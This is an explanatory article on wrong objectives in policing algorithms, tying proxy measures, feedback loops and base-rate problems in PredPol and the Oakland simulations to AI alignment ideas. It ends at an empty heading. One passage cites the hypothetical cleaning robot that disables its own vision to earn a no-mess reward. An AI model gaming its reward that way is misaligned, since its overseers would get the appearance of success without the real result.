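# Wrong Objectives in Policing Algorithms and What They Show About AI Alignment

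## What it means for a policing algorithm to have the wrong objective

Policing algorithms are computer programs that help police and courts decide where to send patrols, whom to watch or detain, and who the person in a photograph might be. Some use past records to predict which streets are likely to have a burglary next week. Others score people, for instance on the chance that the police will arrest a defendant again before trial. Face search systems compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of known people.

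Policing algorithms rarely calculate quite what their buyers wanted. A city wants fewer burglaries, but it can only give a computer quantities it can count. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, has a large literature on what happens when the measured quantity differs from the intended goal. Much of the field's early work concerned hypothetical future machines, but police forces met the same problem using fairly simple statistics, with consequences for real people.

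### From a purpose to a patrol

A city might use an algorithm to reduce burglary. That goal is the system's *purpose*, the result its owners publicly promise. Nobody has a complete list of burglaries, so the city's programmers use the ones that residents report to the police. Reported burglaries are the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that the system predicts in place of its purpose. The programmers fit a model, which is a statistical rule, to several years of police records. Each record gives the block and week of one reported burglary and serves as a *label*, an outcome that the model is trained to reproduce. Every Monday the model scores each block, the software flags the blocks whose scores exceed a *threshold*, and a sergeant sends patrol cars past them. The police force is the *operator*, which runs the system and can change its settings.

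A forecast can be wrong before the sergeant acts on it, because police records omit many crimes. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025) reports that US police heard about only 41% of burglaries and trespasses in 2024, and 75% of car thefts. The figures come from a survey that asks households about crimes whether or not they called the police. Underreporting does harm mainly when it varies by place, since a map missing the same share of burglaries everywhere would still rank the blocks correctly. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, but residents report 60 in one and 25 in the other. A model trained on those reports will forecast fewer burglaries in the second neighbourhood, which will get fewer patrols because its residents report less. The model will still score well when the city checks it against the next year's reports.

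The police also choose what to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report. A model trained on police records may therefore learn who reports and where officers look, as well as where crime happens. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) makes the same point about such data in general.

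Even a model trained on perfect records could have the wrong objective, because predicting crime accurately is different from reducing it, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. Patrols sent to the right block might witness more burglaries and make more arrests without deterring any. To find out whether patrols deter burglars, a force would have to experiment by sending cars to some flagged blocks and not to others, which is much more work than fitting a model to old records.

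*Objective misspecification* is a gap between an algorithm's purpose and its proxy for that purpose, large enough that the algorithm can do well on the proxy and still fail the purpose. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their futures, that some mismatch is almost unavoidable. The term would therefore be useless if it covered every mismatch.

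If arrests are a poor enough proxy for crime, adding data to a model can make it worse at predicting crime even as it gets better at predicting arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, the person in that neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. But the police are also more likely to arrest that person again. In the paper's simulations, adding the neighbourhood to the model improved its forecasts of arrest and worsened its forecasts of crime, but only when the link between neighbourhood and behaviour was weak. The paper had to use simulated data because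 nobody observes true offending, so a developer who checks a model against arrests alone cannot tell whether that condition holds.

The gap between a measure and the real goal tends to widen under pressure to improve the measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. If the city promotes commanders whose districts report fewer burglaries, a commander can earn promotion by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which improving the measure further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which doing so harms the goal.

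### Missing outcomes, loops and false alarms

Burglary is a fairly easy case because victims notice it and many of them call the police. Other outcomes are recorded only if an official first acts in a certain way. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns what that defendant would have done if released. Earlier bail decisions therefore hide some of the outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. This problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have observable outcomes, is called *selective labels*. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. When the software and a human loan officer disagreed, the company could use repayment records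 to check which was right only if the officer had granted the loan, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's output changes the data that its operators later use to update it. Police patrol a district, record offences there that nobody would have reported, and add them to the database. The next month's model then predicts more crime in that district, so police send more patrols. The loop is stronger for crimes that police discover themselves than for crimes that the public reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* says that victims and witnesses supply around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. This suggests that the loop is weak for burglary and much stronger for drug offences, which seldom have a victim to report them.

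A *false positive* is a person or place that the system flags but that does not have the predicted property. The share of flags that are false positives depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common the outcome is. If 100 of 10,000 blocks will have a burglary this week, a model that flags 90 of those 100 and 5% of the rest will flag 585 blocks, and 495 of them will be false positives. If 1,000 blocks were going to have a burglary, a model with the same error rates would flag 1,350 blocks and be right about two-thirds of them.

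A threshold that works well in one place can work badly in another. Wang and colleagues describe a pretrial risk tool built on data from 1.5 million cases in 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data, and the thresholds used there lead courts to detain too many people.

The officer or judge who reads the output is supposed to catch such errors, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes that less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and similar work: people overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they follow its advice when the advice is wrong. There is evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and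 how accountable people are for the result.

### Accidents, and harms that nobody would call accidents

The widely cited paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective or task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. Or the objective may be correct, but the training data or the model may be too poor to meet it. In the paper's running example, an office cleaning robot rewarded for finding no mess might disable its own vision. A police commander who turns away burglary complaints similarly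 keeps burglaries out of the records without preventing them.

The definition depends on what the designer intended, and it assumes that the intention was harmless. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to this "assumption of benevolent designer intent". They took three of the problems on the 2016 list and looked for real failures that matched. One was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, but federal investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers could review the test drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

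Some harms resulted from the design itself. A contest Netflix ran to improve its film recommendations exposed subscribers' private viewing records, and subscribers brought a class action. Netflix stood to gain more accurate recommendations, while its customers lost privacy. Raji and Dobbe object that whoever controls a system can set its priorities, sometimes fully aware that they conflict with the interests of people with less influence.

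The objection has merit, but it does not refute the definition. Amodei and colleagues set privacy, fairness and security aside as separate concerns, and they acknowledge that side effects matter because they fall on other people. They never claimed that every harm from an AI system is an accident. Raji and Dobbe picked a handful of cases to fit a taxonomy, so those cases cannot show how often institutions are to blame and how often objectives are. Still, there is a practical danger that an investigator who has only Amodei and colleagues' 2016 vocabulary will treat a conflict between a police force and a neighbourhood as an engineering fault.

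### Four explanations for the same harm

Suppose the burglary system has been running for two years, and residents of one district complain that officers keep stopping them for no reason. There are at least four possible explanations:

1. The system had the wrong objective. It predicted reported burglaries well, and they were a bad guide to burglary.
2. It had the right objective and predicted it poorly.
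3. The output was sound and officers misused it, perhaps by treating a flag on a block as grounds to search whoever was standing there.
4. The system did what the operator wanted at other people's expense. The force wanted more stops, and it got them.

Complaints alone don't show whether a policing algorithm has the wrong objective or failed for another reason. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that if bad outcomes count as proof of misalignment, the term becomes an untestable label for any failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which concerns far larger dangers, also calls for tracing a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of them before blaming the objective.

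*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a thought experiment for identifying a wrong objective, the Oracle Test, which it takes from earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask which concerns remain. If the district would still get too many stops even with every reported burglary forecast correctly, inaccurate predictions are not the cause. Data can support this reasoning if there is a second measure of the algorithm's purpose. For example, there is more reason to trust a model trained on reported burglaries if it also tracks the burglaries in a victim survey than if it predicts only reports.

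Poor prediction is easier to detect than a wrong objective, at least in principle. Evaluators can compare the forecasts with what happened, on data the developer did not use, and check whether the system beats a simple alternative such as last year's crime map. Wang and colleagues give an example from medicine. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis and claimed that it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later study measured 0.63. Predicting sepsis was a sensible objective, but the tool did not do it very well. In policing, selective labels make this kind of test less reliable, because performance on the cases with known outcomes may be a poor guide to performance on the rest.

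To establish misuse, investigators need manuals, training records and logs of what officers did after each alert. If only officers who ignored the instructions caused harm, the output was probably sound. Misuse is also a convenient defence for the system's developers, but it gets weaker the easier the misuse was to foresee. Raji and Dobbe describe a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, after which US investigators cited the driver's over-reliance on Autopilot but also faulted how Autopilot checked that the driver was paying attention.

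The explanation that the system served its operator is the hardest to prove, because it depends on what the operator wanted. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs to choose whom to enrol in a programme of extra care. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The usual explanation is that the developers chose a bad proxy for medical need. But perhaps the healthcare system only ever wanted to cut costs, in which case the proxy was fine and the goal was the problem. Contracts, internal performance targets and the operator's response to evidence of harm would help to show which explanation is right. A police force that changes its measure after being shown the harm probably chose it by mistake, but one that keeps it may have wanted those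 results or may have had no budget for a new measure.

Only the first explanation is misspecification in the narrow sense, a mismatch between purpose and proxy. A poor predictor has the right target but predicts it inaccurately, and misuse happens after the system has produced its output. When a system serves its operator at others' expense, the operator sees no mismatch. Wang and colleagues mention police who want to write as many speeding tickets as possible while society wants safer roads. Software that maximised tickets would suit those police, and only someone who had the public's aim in mind would call its objective wrong.

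Whether the objective is wrong depends on whose aims count. A *principal* is a party whose aims the system should serve, and in policing the operator, victims, suspects and the public can all claim to be one. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another, and that it makes no sense to call a complex enough system "aligned" without saying for whom.

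A single setting can put the principals' interests in conflict. If the police force lowers the threshold on the burglary model, patrols will pass more of the blocks where burglars are at work, but officers will also stop more residents who have nothing to do with any burglary. D'Amour notes the same conflict in lending, where a bad loan costs the lender money and a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. Better prediction would reduce both missed burglaries and wrongful stops, but someone would still have to decide how many wrongful stops are acceptable to prevent one burglary. The force makes that decision when it sets the threshold, and the residents it stops by mistake may have no say.

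## PredPol: forecasting where crime will be reported

PredPol was a commercial program much like the burglary system imagined above. It used crime reports to produce daily maps of small boxes where it predicted more crime, for officers to patrol between calls. The Los Angeles police first used it in 2011, and by 2015 almost sixty American cities had it, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023). The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and announced its closure two years later. Studies of PredPol reached very different conclusions, largely because they measured different things. Some checked whether crimes happened in the boxes, some checked who lived in them, and others checked whether crime fell.

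### Crimes as aftershocks

After an earthquake, more earthquakes are likely nearby for a while. Burglaries cluster in a similar way, with a higher risk around a burgled house for some time afterwards. Seismologists describe aftershocks with a *self-exciting point process*, a model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of another. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, applied one to crime. They divided each police district into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and calculated the rate at which they expected crimes in box *n* at time *t*:

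$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

The first term, μ, is the box's background rate, which is high if the box had many crimes over the past 365 days. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the same box, where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers, and ω sets how quickly the increase fades.

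Suppose a box has a background rate of one burglary every 100 days, or 0.01 a day, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary, the sum adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the rate triples to 0.03 a day. Ten days later the addition has shrunk to about 0.007, and after two months it has almost vanished.

Nobody can observe whether one burglary triggered another, so the software had to estimate it. It started with guesses for μ, θ and ω and used them to calculate the probability that each past crime was an aftershock of an earlier one. In the example, a second burglary ten days after the first would have a 42% chance of being an aftershock. The software then used these probabilities to improve its guesses, and repeated both steps until the values barely changed.

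In the version that Mohler and colleagues tested, the program ran at 4 a.m. every day on the latest reports, ranked all the boxes and mapped the top 20 for each shift. It used only the type, place and time of each crime. It flagged 20 boxes however low the risk was, so the level of risk needed for a flag rose and fell with the local crime rate. In a quiet town, the twentieth box might be barely riskier than the streets around it.

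PredPol's formula forecasts the next *reported* crimes, and this forecast is its proxy. The program's purpose was to reduce crime without doing unacceptable harm. Los Angeles eventually limited the program to car theft and theft from cars, and underreporting is a smaller problem for car theft than for many other crimes. But the formula also has no term for what a patrol would achieve. PredPol would give the same rank to two boxes with equally many expected thefts, even if one were on an open street where a police car scares off thieves and the other in a car park that officers cannot see into. The formula also omits any harm to the people officers stop while patrolling a box.

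### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested the program against crime analysts, who already did this job. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, between November 2011 and January 2013, an analyst and the algorithm each drew a map of boxes every day, and officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps differed only in the positions of the boxes, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. The trial ran for 510 days across the three divisions. In two districts of Kent, in England, the researchers compared forecasts with crimes but gave officers neither map.

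Five of the seven authors had ties to PredPol. Mohler and Brantingham had co-founded the company, and Short, Tita and Bertozzi sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. The paper discloses the company ties. Random assignment makes it harder for such interests to bias the data, but the authors could still choose how to analyse the results.

The algorithm was clearly better than the analysts at forecasting where crime would be reported. The table gives the share of target crimes that fell inside each method's boxes when officers were not patrolling them. The simple hotspot maps pick the boxes with the most crimes over the past few days.

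| How the boxes were chosen | Southwest, Los Angeles | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hotspot map, past 3 days | 1.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Hotspot map, past 7 days | 2.9% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Crime analyst | 2.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| PredPol's algorithm | 4.7% | 9.8% | 6.8% |

The hotspot maps in this comparison used at most a week of data, while the algorithm used a year. It also moved its boxes much less than the analyst did. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still on the map thirty days later, against 3% of the analyst's. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from sticking with the blocks that had the most crime over the year, which a simple count in a spreadsheet could also identify. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which similar models beat maps of long-term hotspots, but their trials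 did not include such a map.

The evidence that PredPol reduced crime is weaker. To estimate the effect, the researchers compared each division's daily crime count with the minutes officers spent in the boxes that day. On days when officers used the algorithm's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 the researchers would expect with no patrols in the boxes. On days when officers used the analysts' map, the estimated effect was half as large and could have been due to chance.

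The 7.4% reduction is relative to a hypothetical day when nobody patrolled the boxes. Later accounts often misread it. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes it as a reduction compared with patrols that followed the analysts' maps. The trial does not show that the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' did. The two estimates differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, but the standard error of that difference, a measure of its likely random error, is about 0.7. Foothill averaged 5.6 target crimes a day under either map, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 under the algorithm's and 8.9 under the analyst's. With so few days of data, a real difference of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed.

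Another problem with the estimate is that the map was assigned at random but the amount of patrol was not. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer. On a day with many burglaries they would have more calls and less time for the boxes, so crime would appear to fall as patrols increased even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Mohler and colleagues also projected savings of about $17 million a year if all of Los Angeles used the algorithm, again compared with no patrols in the boxes. They counted what each crime costs victims, police, courts and offenders. They did not subtract officers' pay for the hours they spent in the boxes, or put a price on being stopped by the police.

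### What happened when the boxes changed

Jabri, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, studied the boxes without relying on how busy officers were. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents and 24 PredPol boxes per district in each shift. On 20 November 2019 the police there added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes in the day-shift forecast, which changed where the boxes fell. PredPol kept calculating boxes by the old rule but stopped sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes chosen by the same rule when officers received them and when they did not, adjusting for each box's usual crime level and recent crimes.

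Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in a shift, from an average of 9.3, a fall of around 30%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no effect to a reduction of nearly 6 incidents. Jabri also found that crime fell across the box and the eight surrounding it combined, so offenders do not seem to have simply moved next door.

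Jabri had no record of where patrol cars went, so the evidence that officers responded to the maps is indirect. Reports of gunshots rose in the boxes officers were given, perhaps because officers heard the shots or because residents are more willing to call when police are near. If officers skipped many boxes, their visits to the rest must have prevented even more than 30% of serious crime. That is a lot to expect from visits that PredPol recommended should last about six minutes an hour.

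The effects on arrests differed by race. In the boxes officers received, they arrested fewer white people for serious violent crime, while arrests of Black people hardly changed. The evidence for this difference was weak within the boxes and stronger once Jabri added the surrounding blocks. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents seem to have gone up, though the increase was only marginally statistically significant. Officers have wide discretion over whom to pull over, and a box drawn to prevent car theft can lead them to stop a driver for a broken light, a harm that PredPol never measured. Jabri concludes that targeting neighbourhoods in this way may mean trading racial equity for crime prevention.

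If both findings hold up, PredPol's proxy was good enough to help prevent crime, but the program still failed to keep its harms to an acceptable level, which was also part of its purpose. Better forecasts alone would not fix that failure.

### Why Los Angeles could not tell whether it worked

The Los Angeles police had trouble establishing how much time officers spent patrolling PredPol's boxes, which they needed to know to check whether the program helped. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) compared two records of patrol time, one based on codes officers entered when they arrived and left, and the other on satellite tracking of their cars. For 2018, the codes showed 3,877 hours in PredPol boxes in the Devonshire area, while satellite tracking showed 901. In the Harbor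 area, the codes showed 9 hours and satellite tracking showed 373.

Officers recorded 41% more patrol time in the boxes in 2018 than in 2017, while vehicle crime fell 3%. The inspector general did not treat this as evidence that PredPol worked, because the patrol figures were unreliable and many other things affect crime.

The tracking data for January 2019 show 24,247 visits to boxes, 74% of which lasted less than a minute. Many were probably cars passing through on their way elsewhere. The box with the most visits, 458 in a month, contained a police facility. The average stop in the 2011–2013 trials lasted about 20 minutes, but officers logged those stops themselves and would not have logged every drive past. The trials tested a use of PredPol quite different from what most Los Angeles officers were doing with it by 2019.

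The inspector general noted that the short visits also limited the harm, since officers who drive through in thirty seconds are unlikely to stop anyone. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the police chief announced changes to the programme seven months after the review. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020.

### Who lived in the boxes

In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and the website Gizmodo published an analysis of PredPol's forecasts. Gizmodo had found the forecasts on an unprotected server linked from the Los Angeles police website. The reporters matched 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties to census data on the surrounding neighbourhoods.

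In 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 27, they had a larger share of households earning under $45,000 a year. In 20 places, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods that received fewer predictions than the median neighbourhood or none at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places. But the pattern was uneven. Within a typical jurisdiction, the correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of the population was 0.16, and in some places many of the predictions were for shopping-centre car parks in wealthier white areas.

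Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that the software had no information about who lived where, and that some areas got more boxes because residents there reported more crime. That is roughly how the formula works, but neither his reply nor The Markup's data can show whether those areas also had more crime. His explanation is fairly plausible for car theft or robbery, but much less so for drug offences, which police mostly find themselves. PredPol made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey. The company said it told forces to leave out crimes that depend on officers' discretion, and a well-known simulation with Oakland's drug records illustrates why. Piscataway's drug forecasts were therefore a misuse of the software, but the company could have blocked them.

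PredPol's founders knew about the racial disparity. The Markup describes a 2018 study, led by one of them, which estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found an adjustment to the algorithm that reduced the gap but made the forecasts less accurate. The company did not adopt the adjustment or send the study to its police customers. MacDonald said the adjusted version would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

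That argument should be taken seriously, because many victims of crime live in the blocks that PredPol targeted. But the company itself chose between protecting them and spreading patrols more evenly, without showing the police forces that there was a choice.

The Markup could not show that the boxes led to more stops or arrests, because almost no force would say when officers had visited them. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the boxes were about the same on days with and without a prediction. The analysis shows who would have had more police nearby if forces had followed the maps, though many may not have.

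### Counting hits in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough patrol records for The Markup to check PredPol's forecasts one by one. Its officers had visited only 129 of 23,760 boxes, and the department said those visits were coincidences. If officers patrol a box and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented a crime. Because Plainfield's officers had visited so few boxes, The Markup could leave those out and still have nearly all the data.

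The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published with Wired in 2023, compared the remaining 23,631 predictions with crimes reported between February and December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the box during the predicted shift. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under half a per cent, were correct.

No forecaster could have done well on the headline measure. Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in those ten months, a little over one a day, while PredPol issued about 80 boxes a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect forecaster would have been right at most 336 times in 23,631, or 1.4%. The true maximum is somewhat higher because overlapping boxes could match the same crime. The Markup found that 32 predictions matched only 20 different robberies and assaults.

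PredPol would score almost as badly by this measure even where it seemed to do well, because crime on any one block in any one shift is so rare that nearly every box is a false positive. In the Southwest trial in Los Angeles, where the algorithm predicted more than twice as many crimes as the analyst, 46 crimes fell in roughly 4,680 boxes, or about one for every hundred. In the city Jabri studied, where the boxes may have cut serious crime by 30%, there were 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes.

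A fairer test compares the share of crimes that fell inside PredPol's boxes with the share that would have fallen inside boxes chosen at random or from a simple hotspot map. In Plainfield, 34 of 336 crimes, or 10%, fell inside PredPol's boxes. The Markup judged this only "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". For robberies and aggravated assaults, that seems too harsh. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or around 465 boxes of the size The Markup used for matching. PredPol issued about 19 predictions a day for these crimes, each lasting just under half a day, so an average of about nine boxes were active at once, covering roughly 2% of the city. Random boxes would therefore have contained roughly 2% of the robberies and assaults, while PredPol's contained 20 of 139, or 14%. For burglaries, the same calculation gives about 3% for random boxes, while PredPol's contained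 8 of 116, or 7%, a difference that could be partly luck.

These figures are rough, and chance is a weak baseline because robberies in most cities concentrate on a few busy streets that officers already know. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The audit does not compare PredPol's predictions with those of such officers or with a map of last year's robberies, so it cannot show whether the software added anything to what Plainfield police already knew.

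The audit shows that the maps would have been a poor guide for patrols. An officer who followed them would have visited more than 200 boxes for each one where a matching crime was reported. Those trips take time and can do harm. "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there," the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup. With fewer boxes a day, the force could have concentrated on the riskiest places, but it would have missed some of the 34 crimes.

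The audit cannot show whether patrols would have prevented crime in Plainfield, because there were hardly any patrols. It also covers only reported crimes in one small city. When Elgin's police complained about the forecasts, the company replied that the software might not work well in places with little crime. Yet it sold the software to Plainfield, which is half Elgin's size, and to Niles, Illinois, which is smaller still and received an average of 231 predictions a day.

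Plainfield's problem was mostly that crimes were rare and there were too many boxes, which a better proxy for crime would not have changed. The force paid $20,500 for its first year, and Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the money might have been better spent on the department's mentoring programme for children. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant praising the software for predicting a restaurant robbery to within ten feet, though a few of nearly 24,000 predictions are likely to be that close.

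### After PredPol

Geolitica announced in 2023 that it would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a product called ResourceRouter, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* describes the product's own daily patrol forecasts for all "Part 1" crimes, the FBI's category for serious offences such as robbery and burglary. SoundThinking (2025) reported that the product's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, and its announcement emphasised tracking patrols and sending information to officers' phones more than prediction. Some agencies now apply prediction to individual drivers instead of city blocks. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes a 404 Media investigation that found US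 Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

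## Oakland: how patrols can distort the data that direct them

PredPol's maps came from police records, and officers add to those records wherever they patrol. The best-known demonstration of the resulting feedback loop is a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California. Oakland's police did not use PredPol, and The Markup notes that the study involved none of the company's actual predictions.

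### Drug records and drug use

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) in San Francisco set out to compare police records of drug crime with actual drug use. They built a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. They then used answers about drug use from a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid of the city.

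The estimated drug users were spread across Oakland in much the same way as its population, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. In 2010, these areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The survey, however, suggested that these groups used drugs at about the same rate.

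The algorithm produced that result without a feedback loop, simply by carrying the pattern of past enforcement forward. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crimes in flagged squares, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. Over the year, its forecasts for flagged squares rose further and further above those for other squares. But the 20% assumption also limited the distortion. The extra crimes were always a fifth of those already on record, so they could never inflate a square's record by more than a fifth, and the distortion would eventually have levelled off.

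One objection to the study is that people do not always use drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Home addresses are a worse guide to the other third, which includes drug dealing. The national survey may also fit Oakland poorly. Still, only an enormous error in the estimates could explain a 200-fold gap.

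Evidence from New York also suggests that drug records follow enforcement. *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral thesis (Isaac, 2018), cites research showing that arrests there for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their strategy. Marijuana use is unlikely to have grown twentyfold in those nine years.

### An urn with two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a deliberately simple model to show how far such a loop could go if nothing limited it. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and nobody else reports crimes. An urn holds one ball for each crime the officer has found so far, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball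 of the same colour to the urn. An area with 70% of past discoveries therefore has a 70% chance of getting the next patrol.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 60% of visits to A and 40% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so A should get 60% of them. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, the officer at first visits both areas equally often, and 60% of the discoveries come from A, which is the right share. But as these discoveries add balls to the urn, the officer starts going to A more often. Once A gets 60% of the visits, the ratio of discoveries in A to those in B is 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.4, or 69 to 31. That pushes A's share of the urn above 60%, so the officer goes to A even more often.

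To see where this ends, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of red and black balls. The chance of visiting A is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so an average day adds 0.6*a*/(*a* + *b*) red balls and 0.4*b*/(*a* + *b*) black ones. Dividing the second quantity by the first shows how fast B's count grows relative to A's:

$$\frac{db}{da} = \frac{0.4\,b}{0.6\,a} = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{b}{a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = C\,a^{2/3}$$

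The constant *C* depends on how many balls the urn held at the start. Whenever A's count grows eightfold, B's grows only fourfold. If each area starts with 10 records, B will have 40 when A has 80, and will get a third of the patrols. When A has 10,000, B will have 1,000 and get about 9%. B's share keeps falling towards zero, although B has two-thirds as much crime as A.

This calculation follows the average path and ignores chance. Ensign and colleagues used an existing theorem about urns to prove that the random process has the same result. In the long run, the area with the higher discovery rate gets all the patrols, however small the gap. With discovery rates of 11% and 10%, the officer still ends up abandoning the second area.

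The proof does not establish how long this takes. In the example above, A would need about 19,000 daily patrols, or 52 years, to reach 10,000 records. The process is faster if the software discards old records, as PredPol did, because recent discoveries then make up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

That simulation used data from two areas of Oakland. The police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the first area and 7 in the second, but Lum and Isaac's data implied 3.69 incidents of drug use a day in the first and 2.36 in the second. If the police had allocated patrols in proportion to drug use, they would have sent them to the first area 61% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, that area's share of patrols approached 100%.

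If the two areas have exactly the same amount of crime, the patrols settle at a split between them that depends on chance and on the records the police started with. Suppose a force begins with 60 records from one neighbourhood and 20 from the other. On average, the first neighbourhood will get 75% of the patrols indefinitely, and the force will never learn that the two are equally safe.

An evaluator could easily miss the problem. When A gets 90% of the patrols, 93% of discoveries come from A, so a model that forecasts discoveries will look accurate while giving a badly wrong picture of crime. Discoveries were a good proxy for crime at the start, when the officer visited both areas equally, but became a bad one because the officer used them to decide where to patrol.

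### Discounting what heavy patrols find

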